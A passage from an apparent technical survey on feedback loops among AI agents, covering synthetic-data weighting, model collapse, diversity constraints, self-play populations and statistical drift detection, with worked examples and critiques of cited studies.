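With equal amounts of real and synthetic data, the optimal weight on the real data, w*, is 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. If only 10% of the samples are real, w* is 0.28.

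The formula also implies that the best mixture reduces the long-run squared error to w* times the error from using only the latest real data, which is 62% in the first case and 28% in the second. Pooling all samples without labels reduces it to 67% and 53%. Knowing which samples are real therefore helps little when half the data are real, but it nearly halves the error when 10% are. If the real data get too little weight, about 1% or less with 100 synthetic samples per round, the error in the estimated variance grows without limit.

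Synthetic data help in this setting because the previous model retains some information from the real data that the developer has discarded. He et al. had in mind cases such as when privacy laws limit how long a company may keep records. A developer who could keep the real data would do better. If the world did not change, ten rounds of real data alone would reduce the error to 10% of the error from one round. If the world does change, old real data also lose value, so a sensible rule would discount anchor data only as fast as the world changes and discount agent-written data further.

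Such a rule needs reliable labels, for which He and colleagues suggest watermarks and statistical detectors. Developers could instead keep whatever resembles trusted data, but this can speed up collapse when the trusted data are incomplete, as Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*. For example, a hospital that selects synthetic records by their similarity to those of its own patients would discard accurate records of conditions it rarely sees. In their experiments, building a common reference from several organizations' data, without sharing the raw records, reduced the loss of diversity.

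An operator also can't tell whether a record is anchor data just from who wrote it, because agents can influence records they didn't write. In the road example, every car in the traffic count has a human driver, but the drivers chose their roads based on the forecasts. Discounting agent-written records would change nothing, because there aren't any. The operator would need traffic counts from before the forecasts began, or counts of drivers who didn't receive them.

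In *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) propose combining decay with provenance checks. Their framework, which they have not yet tested, filters out memories that come from untrusted sources or have gone too long without a successful retrieval. It also keeps a permanent log of raw observations and periodically uses it to correct the agent's working memory. If each update adds an error of at most e and the memory is corrected every N updates, the accumulated error stays around Ne or below, however long the agent runs. Without corrections, it could reach Te after T updates.

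That bound holds only if the log is sound. The log would protect an agent from gradually distorting a user's preference through repeated summaries, because it keeps the user's original words. It wouldn't correct the refund agent's approval rule, because the agent could derive the same rule again from an accurate log.

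## Diversity constraints

A diversity constraint is a rule or objective that keeps agents or their outputs different from one another, mainly so that their errors don't compound. Weighting records by age or source changes which data agents rely on, but similar agents can still all draw the same wrong conclusion from good data.

### Errors that don't cancel

Suppose n agents estimate the same quantity, and each agent's error has variance σ². If a share ρ of that variance comes from something common to all of them, such as overlapping training data, then ρ is also the correlation between any two agents' errors. Averaging leaves the common part untouched and divides the rest by n, so the error of the average has variance

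σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the agents' errors are independent, averaging ten agents leaves 10% of one agent's variance. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.5, it leaves 55%, and averaging a thousand agents would still leave just over 50%. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) expresses the same relation as an effective group size, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). Ten agents with ρ = 0.5 have an effective size of 1.8, and adding more agents cannot raise it above 2.

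In a feedback loop, the remaining error returns as data. If the nine forecasting agents, with a collective influence of L = 0.9, each add a fresh random error to their forecasts every round, the feed's variance is 0.47σ² when the errors are independent, 2.4σ² when ρ = 0.5 and 4.3σ² when they are identical. Independent errors make the loop less noisy but don't change L, because all nine agents still raise their forecasts when the feed rises. Lowering L would require some of them to respond differently to the same figure.

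Language models from different companies appear to share many errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 forecasting questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro and found an average error correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Some of this correlation would arise between any forecasters, since they tend to be wrong about the same unexpected events.

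Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, found an even higher correlation of 0.96 among daily stock recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, although no model had access to the others' answers. When all three recommended buying or selling in a calm market, they all recommended buying 97% of the time. The majority recommendation was right 59.9% of the time, compared with an estimated 64.9% for independent models of the same accuracy. The comparison excludes every case in which any model recommended holding. More than a quarter of DeepSeek's recommendations were to sell, so most of those must have been among the excluded cases, and the models probably disagreed more than the correlation suggests.

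Voting doesn't remove shared errors either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and between more accurate models. Replacing every agent's model with a better one could therefore make a population less diverse.

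### Where and how to impose diversity

A designer can make agents differ at several points, each of which leaves something in common.

| Where | Constraint | What the agents may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Each model learns from a different part of the data | Architecture and training method |
| Models | Agents run on models from different developers | Much of the text the models learned from |
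| Prompts and roles | Agents get different instructions or personas | Weights |
| Outputs | The system rejects or penalizes outputs that resemble earlier ones | Whatever made the outputs similar |
| Who reads whom | Agents first work alone or in separate groups | Weights and instructions |

There are two standard ways to write the constraint. If ℓ_i is agent i's loss and D is a measure of diversity, a bound requires a minimum level of diversity:

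minimize (1/n) Σ_i ℓ_i subject to D ≥ D_min

A penalty instead puts a price κ on similarity, by subtracting a reward for diversity from the loss:

minimize (1/n) Σ_i ℓ_i − κD

For example, let two agents forecast a quantity whose true value is 100, with squared error as the loss and the distance between their forecasts as D. A bound of D ≥ 10 gives forecasts of 95 and 105, and so does a penalty with κ = 5. The average forecast is still 100, but an agent that acts on its own forecast is off by 5.

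A penalty and a bound behave differently when the designer misjudges the diversity measure D or the penalty weight κ. If D is the squared distance, a penalty with κ below 0.25 has no effect, and one with κ above 0.25 drives the forecasts apart without limit. A bound can't cause unlimited divergence, but it forces agents to differ even when this greatly worsens their performance.

### Splitting the data among several models

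Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether it is better to train one model or several on a fixed amount of text. They split about 0.8 million tokens of Wikipedia text at random into 1, 2, 4 or 16 equal parts and trained a separate copy of a small language model on each part. Each copy then wrote continuations of the passages in its part. They pooled and shuffled all the continuations and divided them equally among the copies as training data for the next round. They repeated this for ten rounds, once with OPT-125m and once with GPT-2, and measured the models' average perplexity on other Wikipedia text.

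Their measure of diversity comes from ecology. Hill-Shannon diversity is the effective number of equally common types in a population:

D = exp(−Σ_m w_m ln w_m)

where w_m is the share of model m. Four equally common models give D = 4, while two models with shares of 90% and 10% give about 1.4. The Vendi Score applies the same formula to the similarities between texts.

The single model did best at first because it learned from all of the original text. It had the lowest average perplexity over the first three rounds with OPT-125m and the first two with GPT-2. It then deteriorated quickly, and the groups of four did best over all ten rounds with both kinds of model. The groups of sixteen started badly but improved over time. When Hodel and West extended the OPT-125m runs to twenty rounds, the best number of models kept rising. With versions of about 350 million parameters, the single model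 collapsed faster, and the best number over ten rounds rose from four to sixteen.

Fresh data helped but didn't replace diversity. When Hodel and West replaced 10% of the generated text with original text in every round, perplexity fell, most for the single model. This narrowed the gap between one model and several, but the best number of models in each round hardly changed. Random sampling helped less. The main runs chose words without randomness, and raising the temperature to 0.5 made almost no difference. A temperature of 1 slightly helped the single model and slightly hurt the groups, and a temperature of 2 seriously harmed the groups.

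Slower updating could also explain these results, since each model in a group of sixteen takes only a sixteenth as many training steps per round. Hodel and West checked this by training a single model on smaller amounts of its own output, and its perplexity was similar whatever the amount. Two identical models that each trained on all the data still collapsed, so extra copies alone didn't help. Pairing OPT-125m with GPT-2 worked better than pairing either one with a copy of itself.

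The experiment is less informative about how much the models need to differ. Because all models in a group have equal shares, D equals the number of models and stays at 16 however similar they become. They probably did become more similar, because every model trained on a random sample of the same pool from the second round on, and models that train on one another's outputs tend to converge. The original passages also served as prompts in every round, so human text continued to guide what the models wrote about.

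### Agents that read one another

Agents that start with different ideas can become more alike by talking to each other. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, call this structural coupling, meaning that interaction ties agents' thinking together and narrows what they explore. In their experiments, a group of agents, usually three copies of DeepSeek-V3, discussed a research topic for several rounds and then wrote one proposal. The main experiments ran 50 separate discussions on each of 20 topics in each setting. The researchers measured diversity with the unnormalized Vendi Score, so a score of 3 means that a set of proposals was as varied as three unrelated ones.

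Roles had a large effect on the variety of ideas. Across all topics combined, groups of agents playing first-year PhD students scored 8.1, while groups playing senior experts from different fields scored 4.6. In groups with a leader, the other agents mostly worked within the leader's framing. Their messages had an average cosine similarity of 0.63 to the leader's opening message, compared with 0.44 between later messages and the first speaker's in the student groups. Among agents that talked as equals, those playing senior researchers produced slightly more variety than those playing junior ones (3.0 versus 2.9 per topic), so seniority alone didn't narrow the ideas.

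Using different models also helped. When the three "students" ran on DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, their score per topic rose from 2.75 to 3.40. This is more encouraging than what Kong and colleagues found. Mixing models did not restore diversity in their study and was one of thirteen interventions that failed. But the students' discussions were much shorter and had a set task.

Chen and colleagues report mixed evidence for their conclusion that isolating agents preserves diversity. They tried a blind first round, in which agents wrote without seeing one another's ideas, and random subgroups that changed every round. Blind writing made the start of the discussion more varied, and subgroups kept agents criticizing one another for longer. However, the final proposals were less varied after blind writing than when agents read everything from the start. With DeepSeek-V3 as senior researchers,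 the scores were 2.67 after blind writing and 3.13 with full visibility, while with DeepSeek-V3 as students there was almost no difference. With GPT-5.1, blind writing scored 2.53, well above the standard discussion format (1.66) but below full visibility (2.82).

This may be because the score compares separate discussions, each of which produced only one proposal. When agents read everything, a chance early remark can send each discussion in its own direction. When three agents first write alone, every discussion begins with a similar spread of ideas and may end in a similar compromise. Isolation could then preserve differences between agents within a group while making separate groups more alike.

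Two other findings need caution. Chen and colleagues report that larger groups use their diversity less efficiently, because the diversity score divided by the number of agents fell from 1.03 with three agents to 0.47 with seven. But the score itself rose from 3.09 to 3.32. It measures variety across 50 discussions, so there was no reason to expect it to grow in proportion to group size. The scores for groups without special roles also conflict. One table gives 3.09 per topic, well above the 2.29 for groups with a leader, but another implies 1.66, well below the leader groups' score.

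### Training against a varied population

In self-play, an agent learns a game by playing against copies of itself, so its own behaviour produces the data it learns from. This loop can repeat the same strategies without improving the agent overall. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, training against an agent that always plays rock produces a version that plays paper. Training against paper produces scissors, and training against scissors produces rock again, so the fourth version is the same as the first even though each version beats the one before it.

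Fictitious self-play prevents this by training the agent against an equal mixture of all its past versions, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains. In rock-paper-scissors, if the pool contains mostly paper, new versions play scissors until there are enough of them to make rock the better reply. Over time the three moves approach equal shares, and no opponent can exploit an agent that picks its moves at random in those proportions. The best reply still changes, but less and less often, because each new version is a smaller part of the pool. Forecasts based on all past data become steadier for the same reason.

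However, the agent wastes many games on weak old versions, so prioritized fictitious self-play chooses opponents by how informative they are. One common rule weights each opponent by x(1 − x), where x is the agent's win rate against it. An evenly matched opponent gets a weight of 0.25, and one the agent beats 90% of the time gets 0.09.

DeepMind's AlphaStar, which defeated professional StarCraft II players in 2019, extended this idea to a league. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025), the league had three kinds of agents. Main agents learned to play well against everyone, main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the main agents, and league exploiters looked for weaknesses in the whole population. Leagues are still in use. The agents in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raced their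 own past versions 75% of the time and one of 20 fixed opponents with varied driving styles the rest of the time.

A successor, *Alpha-Kitten* (Ananda Kumar, 2026), tests how much the outside opponents matter by training agents to play Exploding Kittens, a card game with hidden hands and a lot of luck. Past versions of the agent gradually fill the pool of opponents, so one training recipe required at least a 40% chance that the next opponent would be a fixed one, such as a rule-based program. All recipes also included a small reward for spreading choices over several moves, which discourages repetition within one agent but doesn't keep different agents from playing alike.

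Of the five recipes, the one with the bound produced the agents that were hardest for outsiders to beat. The outsiders were a random player, a rule-based program and two language models. But in a playoff among the 20 best trained agents, this recipe's agents finished 17.7th on average, apparently because practising against outsiders had taken time away from learning to beat strong opponents. No single ranking can represent all the playoff results, because in 15% of all possible trios, A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, as in rock-paper-scissors. If coin tosses had decided every pairing, the expected share would have been 25%.

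Varied teachers helped less than varied opponents. Ananda Kumar had some agents start by copying six different teachers and others by copying six stages of one algorithm. After self-play, the second group was stronger. However, one of the varied teachers won 63% of its games against random play while the best won 84%, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of teacher quality.

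Facing varied opponents can also make agents more alike. In *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash one another in shared memory. Each round produced a new champion that had to fight all previous ones. Within each round, the MAP-Elites method imposed diversity by constraining outputs. It sorted programs into cells by how many processes they started and how much memory they covered, and kept only the best program in each cell, so unusual programs didn't have to compete with the overall leader.

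Programs that trained against a single opponent were brittle, each beating about 28% of 294 human-written programs. Training against more past champions made the programs more general, but it also made the champions of separate runs behave more alike. Such training is useful for someone who wants one robust agent, but giving every agent the same varied training could raise ρ, which would be a problem for an operator who needs agents' errors to cancel.

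A population isn't always necessary. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a strategy-game agent only against the current version of itself. It also cites work that reached superhuman play in Stratego using a single learner with a stabilizing term in its training objective. Populations take a lot of computation to train. In a fighting game described in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents trained in a league clearly beat agents that learned independently, but league training took about 700 million steps, compared with 250 million for another population method that also beat the independent learners.

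### What diversity costs

One drawback of diversity is lower accuracy at the start, as in Hodel and West's groups of sixteen. An operator who retrains from scratch every few rounds might never make up the lost accuracy. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a language model rated proposals from the least varied groups slightly higher overall than those from the most varied groups (8.5 to 7.9 out of 10), though it rated the less varied proposals as less workable (6.4 to 8.0). They also warn that when a task has a narrow range of right answers, forcing agents to differ may make them invent things.

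Some tasks require agents to agree. In the naming game, a group that has settled on one word earns 100 points per agent in every encounter. If a diversity constraint made every agent choose at random between two words, half of all encounters would be mismatches and the average would fall to 25. Agents that share a case log also need to agree on what "resolved" means. A designer could require common terms and formats while leaving agents free to reach different judgments.

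Agents can also satisfy a diversity measure without having different ideas. When Kong and colleagues rewarded a model for being different, its conversations diverged into separate kinds of nonsense. Measuring ρ on tasks with known answers fits the purpose of the constraint better, but random answers would also lower ρ. They would raise σ² too, so the designer has to check the whole expression σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). If a constraint on ten agents lowers ρ from 0.5 to 0 but makes each agent's variance six times as large, the variance of their average rises from 0.55 to 0.6 times the original σ², so their combined estimate is worse despite the greater measured diversity.

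## Detecting drift that the agents cause themselves

Memory decay and diversity constraints act in every round, whether or not a feedback loop is doing harm. A drift detector, a statistical test that raises an alarm when incoming data no longer match a reference, lets an operator intervene only when something has changed. Researchers designed most detectors for exogenous drift, and these detectors can miss endogenous drift in several ways.

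### Tests, sums and windows

A two-sample test compares a recent batch of data with a reference batch and calculates how often two batches from the same distribution would differ at least as much. For categories, such as the topics of customer requests, a chi-squared test compares the counts. For numbers, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. The D3 detector trains a small classifier to tell old data from new and raises an alarm if the classifier succeeds.

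A change too small to stand out in one batch can still matter if it persists. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up such changes. After each new measurement x, it updates a running total:

S = max(0, S + x − reference − k)

A CUSUM chart raises an alarm when the cumulative sum S exceeds the threshold h. The allowance k absorbs ordinary fluctuations, and S cannot fall below zero, so a run of good batches doesn't offset later bad ones. JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts*, a software manual, recommends the method for small shifts and gradual drift. The usual choice of k is half the shift that the operator wants to detect, according to the University of the Aegean's *Statistical Process Control* (2026).

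Suppose a group of agents has had a steady error rate, which now rises by 0.005 (half a percentage point) in every batch. The operator sets k = 0.02 and h = 0.2 and uses the old error rate as a fixed reference. For the first four batches, the total rise doesn't exceed k, so S stays at zero. S then grows by 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and so on, reaching 0.18 in batch 12 and 0.225 in batch 13, which triggers the alarm. By then the error rate is 6.5 percentage points above its old level.

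If the reference is instead the average of the previous five batches, the alarm never triggers. Those batches are on average three batches older than the latest one, so the latest error rate is never more than 0.015 above the reference. This is less than k, so S stays at zero however high the error rate climbs. With k = 0.01, the moving reference would trigger an alarm only in batch 43, after a rise of 21.5 percentage points, while a fixed reference would trigger it in batch 11.

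ADWIN (adaptive windowing) chooses its own reference data. It keeps a window of recent measurements, splits it at many points and compares the averages on either side. If the difference at some split is too large to plausibly be chance, ADWIN raises an alarm and drops the older part. The window grows while the data are stable and shrinks after a change. In a feedback loop, the dropped data may be the only data from before the agents had much influence, so an operator should keep a separate copy.

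The choice of window also affects what a detector finds. In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) describe a mean that climbs steadily from 0 to about 10 within a window. The averages of the window's two halves differ by only about 5. They also argue that better accuracy after an alarm doesn't prove that the detector found real drift, because retraining on recent data often helps anyway. On a standard set of electricity data, a simple classifier was right 76.3% of the time. Resetting it at each alarm from DDM, a detector that monitors a model's errors, raised this to 82.4%, but always predicting the previous correct label would have scored 84.8%. Across 11 data streams, ordinary models that retrained on a schedule often did better than models with detectors.

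### Why endogenous drift is hard to see

Detectors can find changes in the inputs without labelled data, but they usually need it to find changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes, as *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) explains. In a feedback loop, the agents may have influenced the labels too. The table shows the nine forecasting agents with a collective influence of L = 0.9, whose customers want 100 units throughout.

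| Round | Shared forecast | Sales feed | Error against the feed | Error against customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 190 | 90 | 0 |
| 10 | 686 | 718 | 31 | 586 |
| 20 | 891 | 902 | 11 | 791 |
| 40 | 987 | 988 | 1 | 887 |

A detector that measures forecast errors against the feed would show steady improvement. A two-sample test on the feed would raise an alarm in the early rounds, but a real boom in sales would trigger the same alarm. By round 40 the feed hardly changes, so a test that compares it with recent data finds no drift, even though the forecasts are almost ten times too high.

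Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, found similar blind spots in simulations. They call endogenous drift "performative" and exogenous drift "intrinsic". In their data streams, certain predictions made similar cases more common. DDM missed this drift in every test because the feedback didn't raise the model's error rate. When the classifier paired with ADWIN caused the drift, ADWIN detected all but the weakest drift but couldn't identify its cause. Once a classifier had pushed the data to a stable state, there was no drift left to detect.

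Using a language model as the judge doesn't solve the problem of detecting drift if the model shares the agents' errors. Simple measures of variety can also be misleading, because agents can use more words while expressing a narrower range of meanings.

*Learning under Distributional Drift* (Zaichyk, 2025) splits the movement of the data distribution into an exogenous part and a part that depends on the learner's actions. It proves that a model's performance record may not contain enough information for any method to identify the drift that will affect the model's next results. In the proof, the distribution makes m small excursions of size δ and returns each time. The total movement is proportional to mδ, but the evidence for telling one path from another is proportional to only mδ². Halving the size of the excursions and doubling their number therefore leaves the total movement unchanged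 but halves the evidence. Zaichyk also shows that using a fixed summary of the data can reduce the movement a monitor registers but never increase it, so a monitor that registers little drift may be tracking the wrong summary.

For loops through messages, Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026), in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, propose a measure that needs no labels:

ε = 1 − H(S′ | S, A) / H(S′ | S)

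S is the message an agent has just received, A is its reply, S′ is the next message it receives, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. ε is the fraction of the uncertainty about S′ that remains once S is known and that A removes, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. Replacing real replies with replies from other turns lowered ε by 87% to 92%, so ε depends on which reply was sent. But many conversations were too short to measure it clearly, and Hafez and colleagues say that they have not yet tested ε as a detector. It may also be better suited to detecting a different fault, because a fall in ε would reveal agents that have stopped responding to one another, whereas agents in a self-reinforcing loop may respond too strongly. If a conversation becomes fully repetitive, ε is undefined because the next message is certain.

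### Finding the cause

In *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, Barboza (2026) simulated drift with known causes and found that different causes left different patterns in the data. In a live system, nobody knows the cause in advance, so an operator needs a comparison that separates the agents' influence from other causes.

The simplest check is a frozen test set of questions and answers from before the agents could influence them. If the agents' scores change, the agents themselves have changed, perhaps through retraining or new memories. But the shop agents would keep passing, because their forecasting rule never changes and all the drift is in the feed. Agents that have correctly learned a new refund policy would fail questions based on the old one. A frozen test can show that agents have changed, but not whether their own outputs caused the change.

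An operator can also run a copy of an agent outside the loop, where it reads only anchor data. If the copy's forecasts rise along with the live agents', the outside world has probably changed. In the example of the ten shops, customers went back to buying 10 units at each shop after the hot week. A copy that read one shop's till receipts would go back to forecasting 10 too, while the live agents' forecasts kept climbing. Withholding the copy's orders from the shared feed wouldn't be enough, because a copy that read the feed would still be influenced by the other agents' orders.

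Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, define feedback in much the same way, as the difference between a model's prediction and the one it would have made if it had never published any. Since other software often depends on a live predictor, switching it off may be impractical. They instead add a little random noise ν to each published prediction and measure its effect on the next prediction ŷ:

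slope = Cov(ŷ_{t+1}, ν_t) / Var(ν_t)

Nothing else in the system is related to the noise, so any real effect must have come through the loop. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) compares the noise to an instrumental variable, the economists' term for a source of variation that affects an outcome through only one route. The standard error of the slope is about s/(σ√n), where s is the natural spread of the next predictions, σ is the spread of the noise and n is the number of predictions. With 10,000 products, a natural spread of 5 units and a noise spread of 1 unit, the standard error is about 0.05.

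Wager and colleagues considered a single predictor, and the test needs a different design for a population. If ten agents each have an influence of 0.1, adding noise to one agent's forecasts gives a slope of 0.1, which looks harmless. If all ten agents' forecasts for a given product receive the same noise, the slope under full retraining is 1, which is the collective influence L. An operator could therefore learn that the loop is at its limit before any drift appears. The test also works after a loop has settled, as long as the data still respond to small changes.

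The evidence for the method comes from a pilot on a search engine's classifier. The researchers added artificial feedback to about 50,000 real log entries, and the method recovered the feedback's approximate shape. The test was demanding because the feedback broke one of the method's assumptions. However, the pilot didn't find a naturally occurring loop.

Gower-Winter and Krempl's group developed a detector that makes larger changes. Their CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection divides cases into groups by the value of a feature, predicts one class for some groups and the other class for the rest, and swaps the predictions after each trial (for example, every 1,000 cases). If a prediction attracts more cases like those that received it, the groups that grow should change with each swap. Exogenous drift should not follow the swaps. The detector compares the first and last 100 cases of each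 trial, then tests whether the changes depended on the predictions.

In simulations with 100,000 cases, Gower-Winter and colleagues detected nearly all feedback except the weakest in data based on real records of loans and water quality. They detected none in credit card data, where only 0.17% of cases belonged to the rarer class. Without any feedback, the detector still raised an alarm in 0% to 20% of runs, a rate they call low even though they had set the test's significance level at 1%. The detector did worse when outside changes came faster than the swaps, or when a real classifier handled some of the cases and the data settled early. It also has to give deliberately wrong predictions for some cases, which would be unacceptable in many hospitals or banks.

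A later method moves the experiment to before deployment. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, assign one of two predictions to each case at random and compare the outcomes with a chi-squared test. Randomization is essential, because the groups that a good classifier separates would have different outcomes even if its predictions had no effect. If the outcome occurs at rates a₀ and a₁ after the two predictions, their formula for the number of cases needed in each group is

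N = 3.841 · [2(a₀ + a₁) − (a₀ + a₁)²] / [2(a₀ − a₁)²]

For rates of 10% and 12%, N is about 1,880. The paper treats N as the minimum for reliable detection, but at that size a typical difference only just reaches the significance threshold, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would require roughly twice as many cases.

Weak effects can take far more data to detect than strong ones. In records from a fashion website that had placed recommended items at random, position had a tiny effect on clicks in the men's section. Samples of 100,000 records revealed this effect only 52% of the time.

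Randomizing individual cases can also fail completely when agents share an environment. Suppose an operator gives half the drivers on a road a random forecast and compares their journey times with the other half's. Both groups sit in the same traffic, so their times match even if the forecasts caused the congestion. The operator would have to randomize whole roads or time periods, which leaves far fewer independent observations.

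### Early signs of model collapse

In feedback loops through training data, some signals may change before a model's test scores get worse. *Silent Collapse* (Zhang, 2026) proposes two, both measured on 2,000 fixed prompts. Anchor entropy is the model's average uncertainty in its predictions, and representation drift is how much its internal representation of the prompts changes from one generation to the next. Both decrease as a model collapses.

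In five runs, Zhang trained small models on a growing share of their own stories. In every run, a warning sign appeared before the collapse was visible. The warning typically came in generation 4 and visible collapse in generation 6. The warning sign was usually a fall in anchor entropy to less than half its original value. Collapse counted as visible when perplexity passed five times its lowest value so far and never recovered.

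The lead time depends partly on these definitions, since a fivefold rise in perplexity is a very late alarm. The planned share of real data also reached zero at generation 4, which a developer would know without a monitor. Zhang's repeat with GPT-2 tests the warning under other conditions. Each entry gives anchor entropy and then perplexity.

| Generation | No intervention | 10% real data | Synthetic share adjusted to entropy |
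|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48; 30.9 | 3.48; 30.9 | 3.48; 30.9 |
| 2 | 2.64; 23.0 | 1.69; 32.9 | 2.80; 23.4 |
| 3 | 2.12; 25.2 | 1.71; 34.0 | 2.63; 21.9 |
| 4 | 1.25; 50.1 | 1.79; 33.8 | 2.51; 21.5 |
| 7 | 0.87; 130.0 | 1.98; 31.9 | 2.55; 20.2 |
| 10 | 0.78; 208.0 | 2.21; 29.7 | 2.46; 21.0 |

Without intervention, entropy fell below half its original value in generation 4. Perplexity had already doubled from its low point by then, so an alarm set at that level would have gone off at the same time. With 10% real data, entropy crossed the warning line in generation 2, but this was a false alarm because the model never collapsed. The smaller early fall in entropy isn't a clear signal either, since entropy was 2.64 in generation 2 of the collapsing run and 2.63 in generation 3 of the adjusted run, which stayed healthy.

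The adjusted runs used Zhang's remedy, which lowers the synthetic share of the training data as entropy falls. On the stories, this prevented collapse in every run and gave a final perplexity of 11.9. A fixed synthetic share of 27%, the average under the adaptive method, did slightly better at 10.9. Zhang replies that a developer wouldn't know the right share in advance, but a fixed share of 50% also prevented collapse, with a perplexity of 13.7. Applying the adaptive method's adjustments in random order prevented it too. The signals are easy enough to compute that they are worth recording, but the experiments give little reason to prefer them to a steady supply of real data.

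### The Agent Stability Index

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes the Agent Stability Index, a broader monitor for groups of language-model agents. The index combines twelve measures, each scaled from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable.

| Category | Weight | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of outputs, similarity of reasoning, calibration of confidence |
| Tool use | 0.25 | Choice, order and settings of tools |
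| Coordination | 0.25 | Agreement, efficiency of handovers, keeping to roles |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Output length, new kinds of error, human intervention |

An agent's first 20 interactions serve as the baseline. The index covers the latest 50 interactions and triggers an alarm if it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

The paper's best-known result, a 42% fall in task success among drifting agents (from 87.3% to 50.6%), comes from a simulation of 847 workflows, not from measured agents. Readers could easily miss this, because Rath's list of limitations refers to "observation windows" of up to 18 months and to data from financial services. In the methods section, however, Rath states that the periods and workflows were simulated, based on assumed characteristics of GPT-4 and Claude models. Rath offers the simulation's parameters on request, but without them a reader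 can't tell how much of the fall was assumed.

Some of the other results are partly circular. Rath finds that workflows with an index below 0.70 needed three times as many human interventions as those above 0.85, but human intervention is one of the measures in the index. The same simulation also produced the reported benefits of the remedies, such as a 70% reduction in drift from adding examples of early behaviour to the prompt.

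The index could still be useful, but its design is poorly suited to detecting feedback loops. No single measure has a weight above 0.10, so if two fell to zero and the other ten stayed perfect, the index would still be at least 0.80. It also counts agreement between agents as a sign of stability. If a loop made all the agents adopt the same wrong answer, their agreement would rise and could offset declines in other measures. An operator would learn more by tracking the twelve measures separately and checking a sample of answers against outside facts.

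### After an alarm

The usual response to drift is to retrain on recent data. If the agents cause the drift themselves, retraining continues the feedback loop and can change the drift's direction. Makowski, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2025), in *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks*, simulated borrowers who adapt to a credit model. Over ten rounds, the data moved further from their starting point when the model was retrained every round than when the model stayed fixed (1.26 versus 1.07 on their distance measure). Retraining still kept accuracy at about 72%, but it needed correct labels every round.

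For cases without new labels, Makowski and colleagues trained a network to undo the drift in the data before the original model received it. When the drift kept the same direction, this raised the original model's accuracy in round ten from 63.2% to 67.5%. The network's own classifier was 76% accurate at first but ended at 56.8%, below the original model without the correction.

A rollback restores earlier weights, instructions or memories, and a reset clears the agents' contexts. Both can remove the effects of drift without removing its cause. If an operator resets the nine forecasting agents to 100 units, the feed shows 190 in the next round and the climb begins again. The operator also has to lower L or change what the agents read. Similarly, an agent whose memory has been restored can relearn the fault if shared records from the faulty period remain.

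Fresh data from outside can repair a model, but a more damaged model needs more data and training. Zhang tested this on models from one collapsing run. A small repair, with 0.5% real data and 400 training steps, brought perplexity down to 57 for the generation-4 model but only to 124 for the generation-8 model. A large repair, with 10% real data and 1,600 steps, brought the two models to 37 and 39. Waiting for the early warning did no harm here, because the generation-4 model recovered slightly better than the generation-2 model under both repairs.

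False alarms cause problems too. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) weighs unnecessary retraining against the longer period of poor performance that results when drift goes undetected. In an agent population, a false alarm can also lead an operator to delete correct memories or undo a justified response to the outside world.

More detectors mean more false alarms. Suppose the normal error rate in the CUSUM example is 10% and each batch contains 25 independent cases. Chance alone then triggers an alarm about once every 80 batches. With a separate detector for each of ten agents, the operator gets a false alarm about every eight batches. Batches of 100 cases would cut each detector's false alarms to fewer than one per 10,000 batches, but they take four times as long to collect.

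Raising the threshold is often a better trade-off. With batches of 25, doubling the threshold h to 0.4 cuts false alarms to about one per agent in 700 batches and delays the alarm for the steadily rising error rate from batch 13 to batch 17. An operator can also start with steps that are easy to reverse, such as pausing writes to a shared store, and run a randomized test before deleting or retraining anything.

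## Resisting feedback or adapting to it

Agents that react strongly to new data follow changes in the outside world quickly, but they also feed chance fluctuations back into the loop. Reacting weakly filters out these fluctuations but causes agents to miss the changes. The scalar model quantifies this trade-off.

### Lag and noise

Suppose real demand b rises by d every round. The value at which the forecasts would settle, b/(1 − L), then rises by d/(1 − L) a round, and in each round the agents close a fraction α(1 − L) of the distance to it. The distance stops changing when the part they close equals the amount by which the settled value moves, which gives

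lag = d / (α(1 − L)²)

Now let the feed also contain fresh random noise with variance σ² in every round. Each update adds α²σ² to the variance of the forecasts and multiplies the variance already there by m², where m = 1 − α(1 − L). The variance settles at

variance = α²σ² / (1 − m²)

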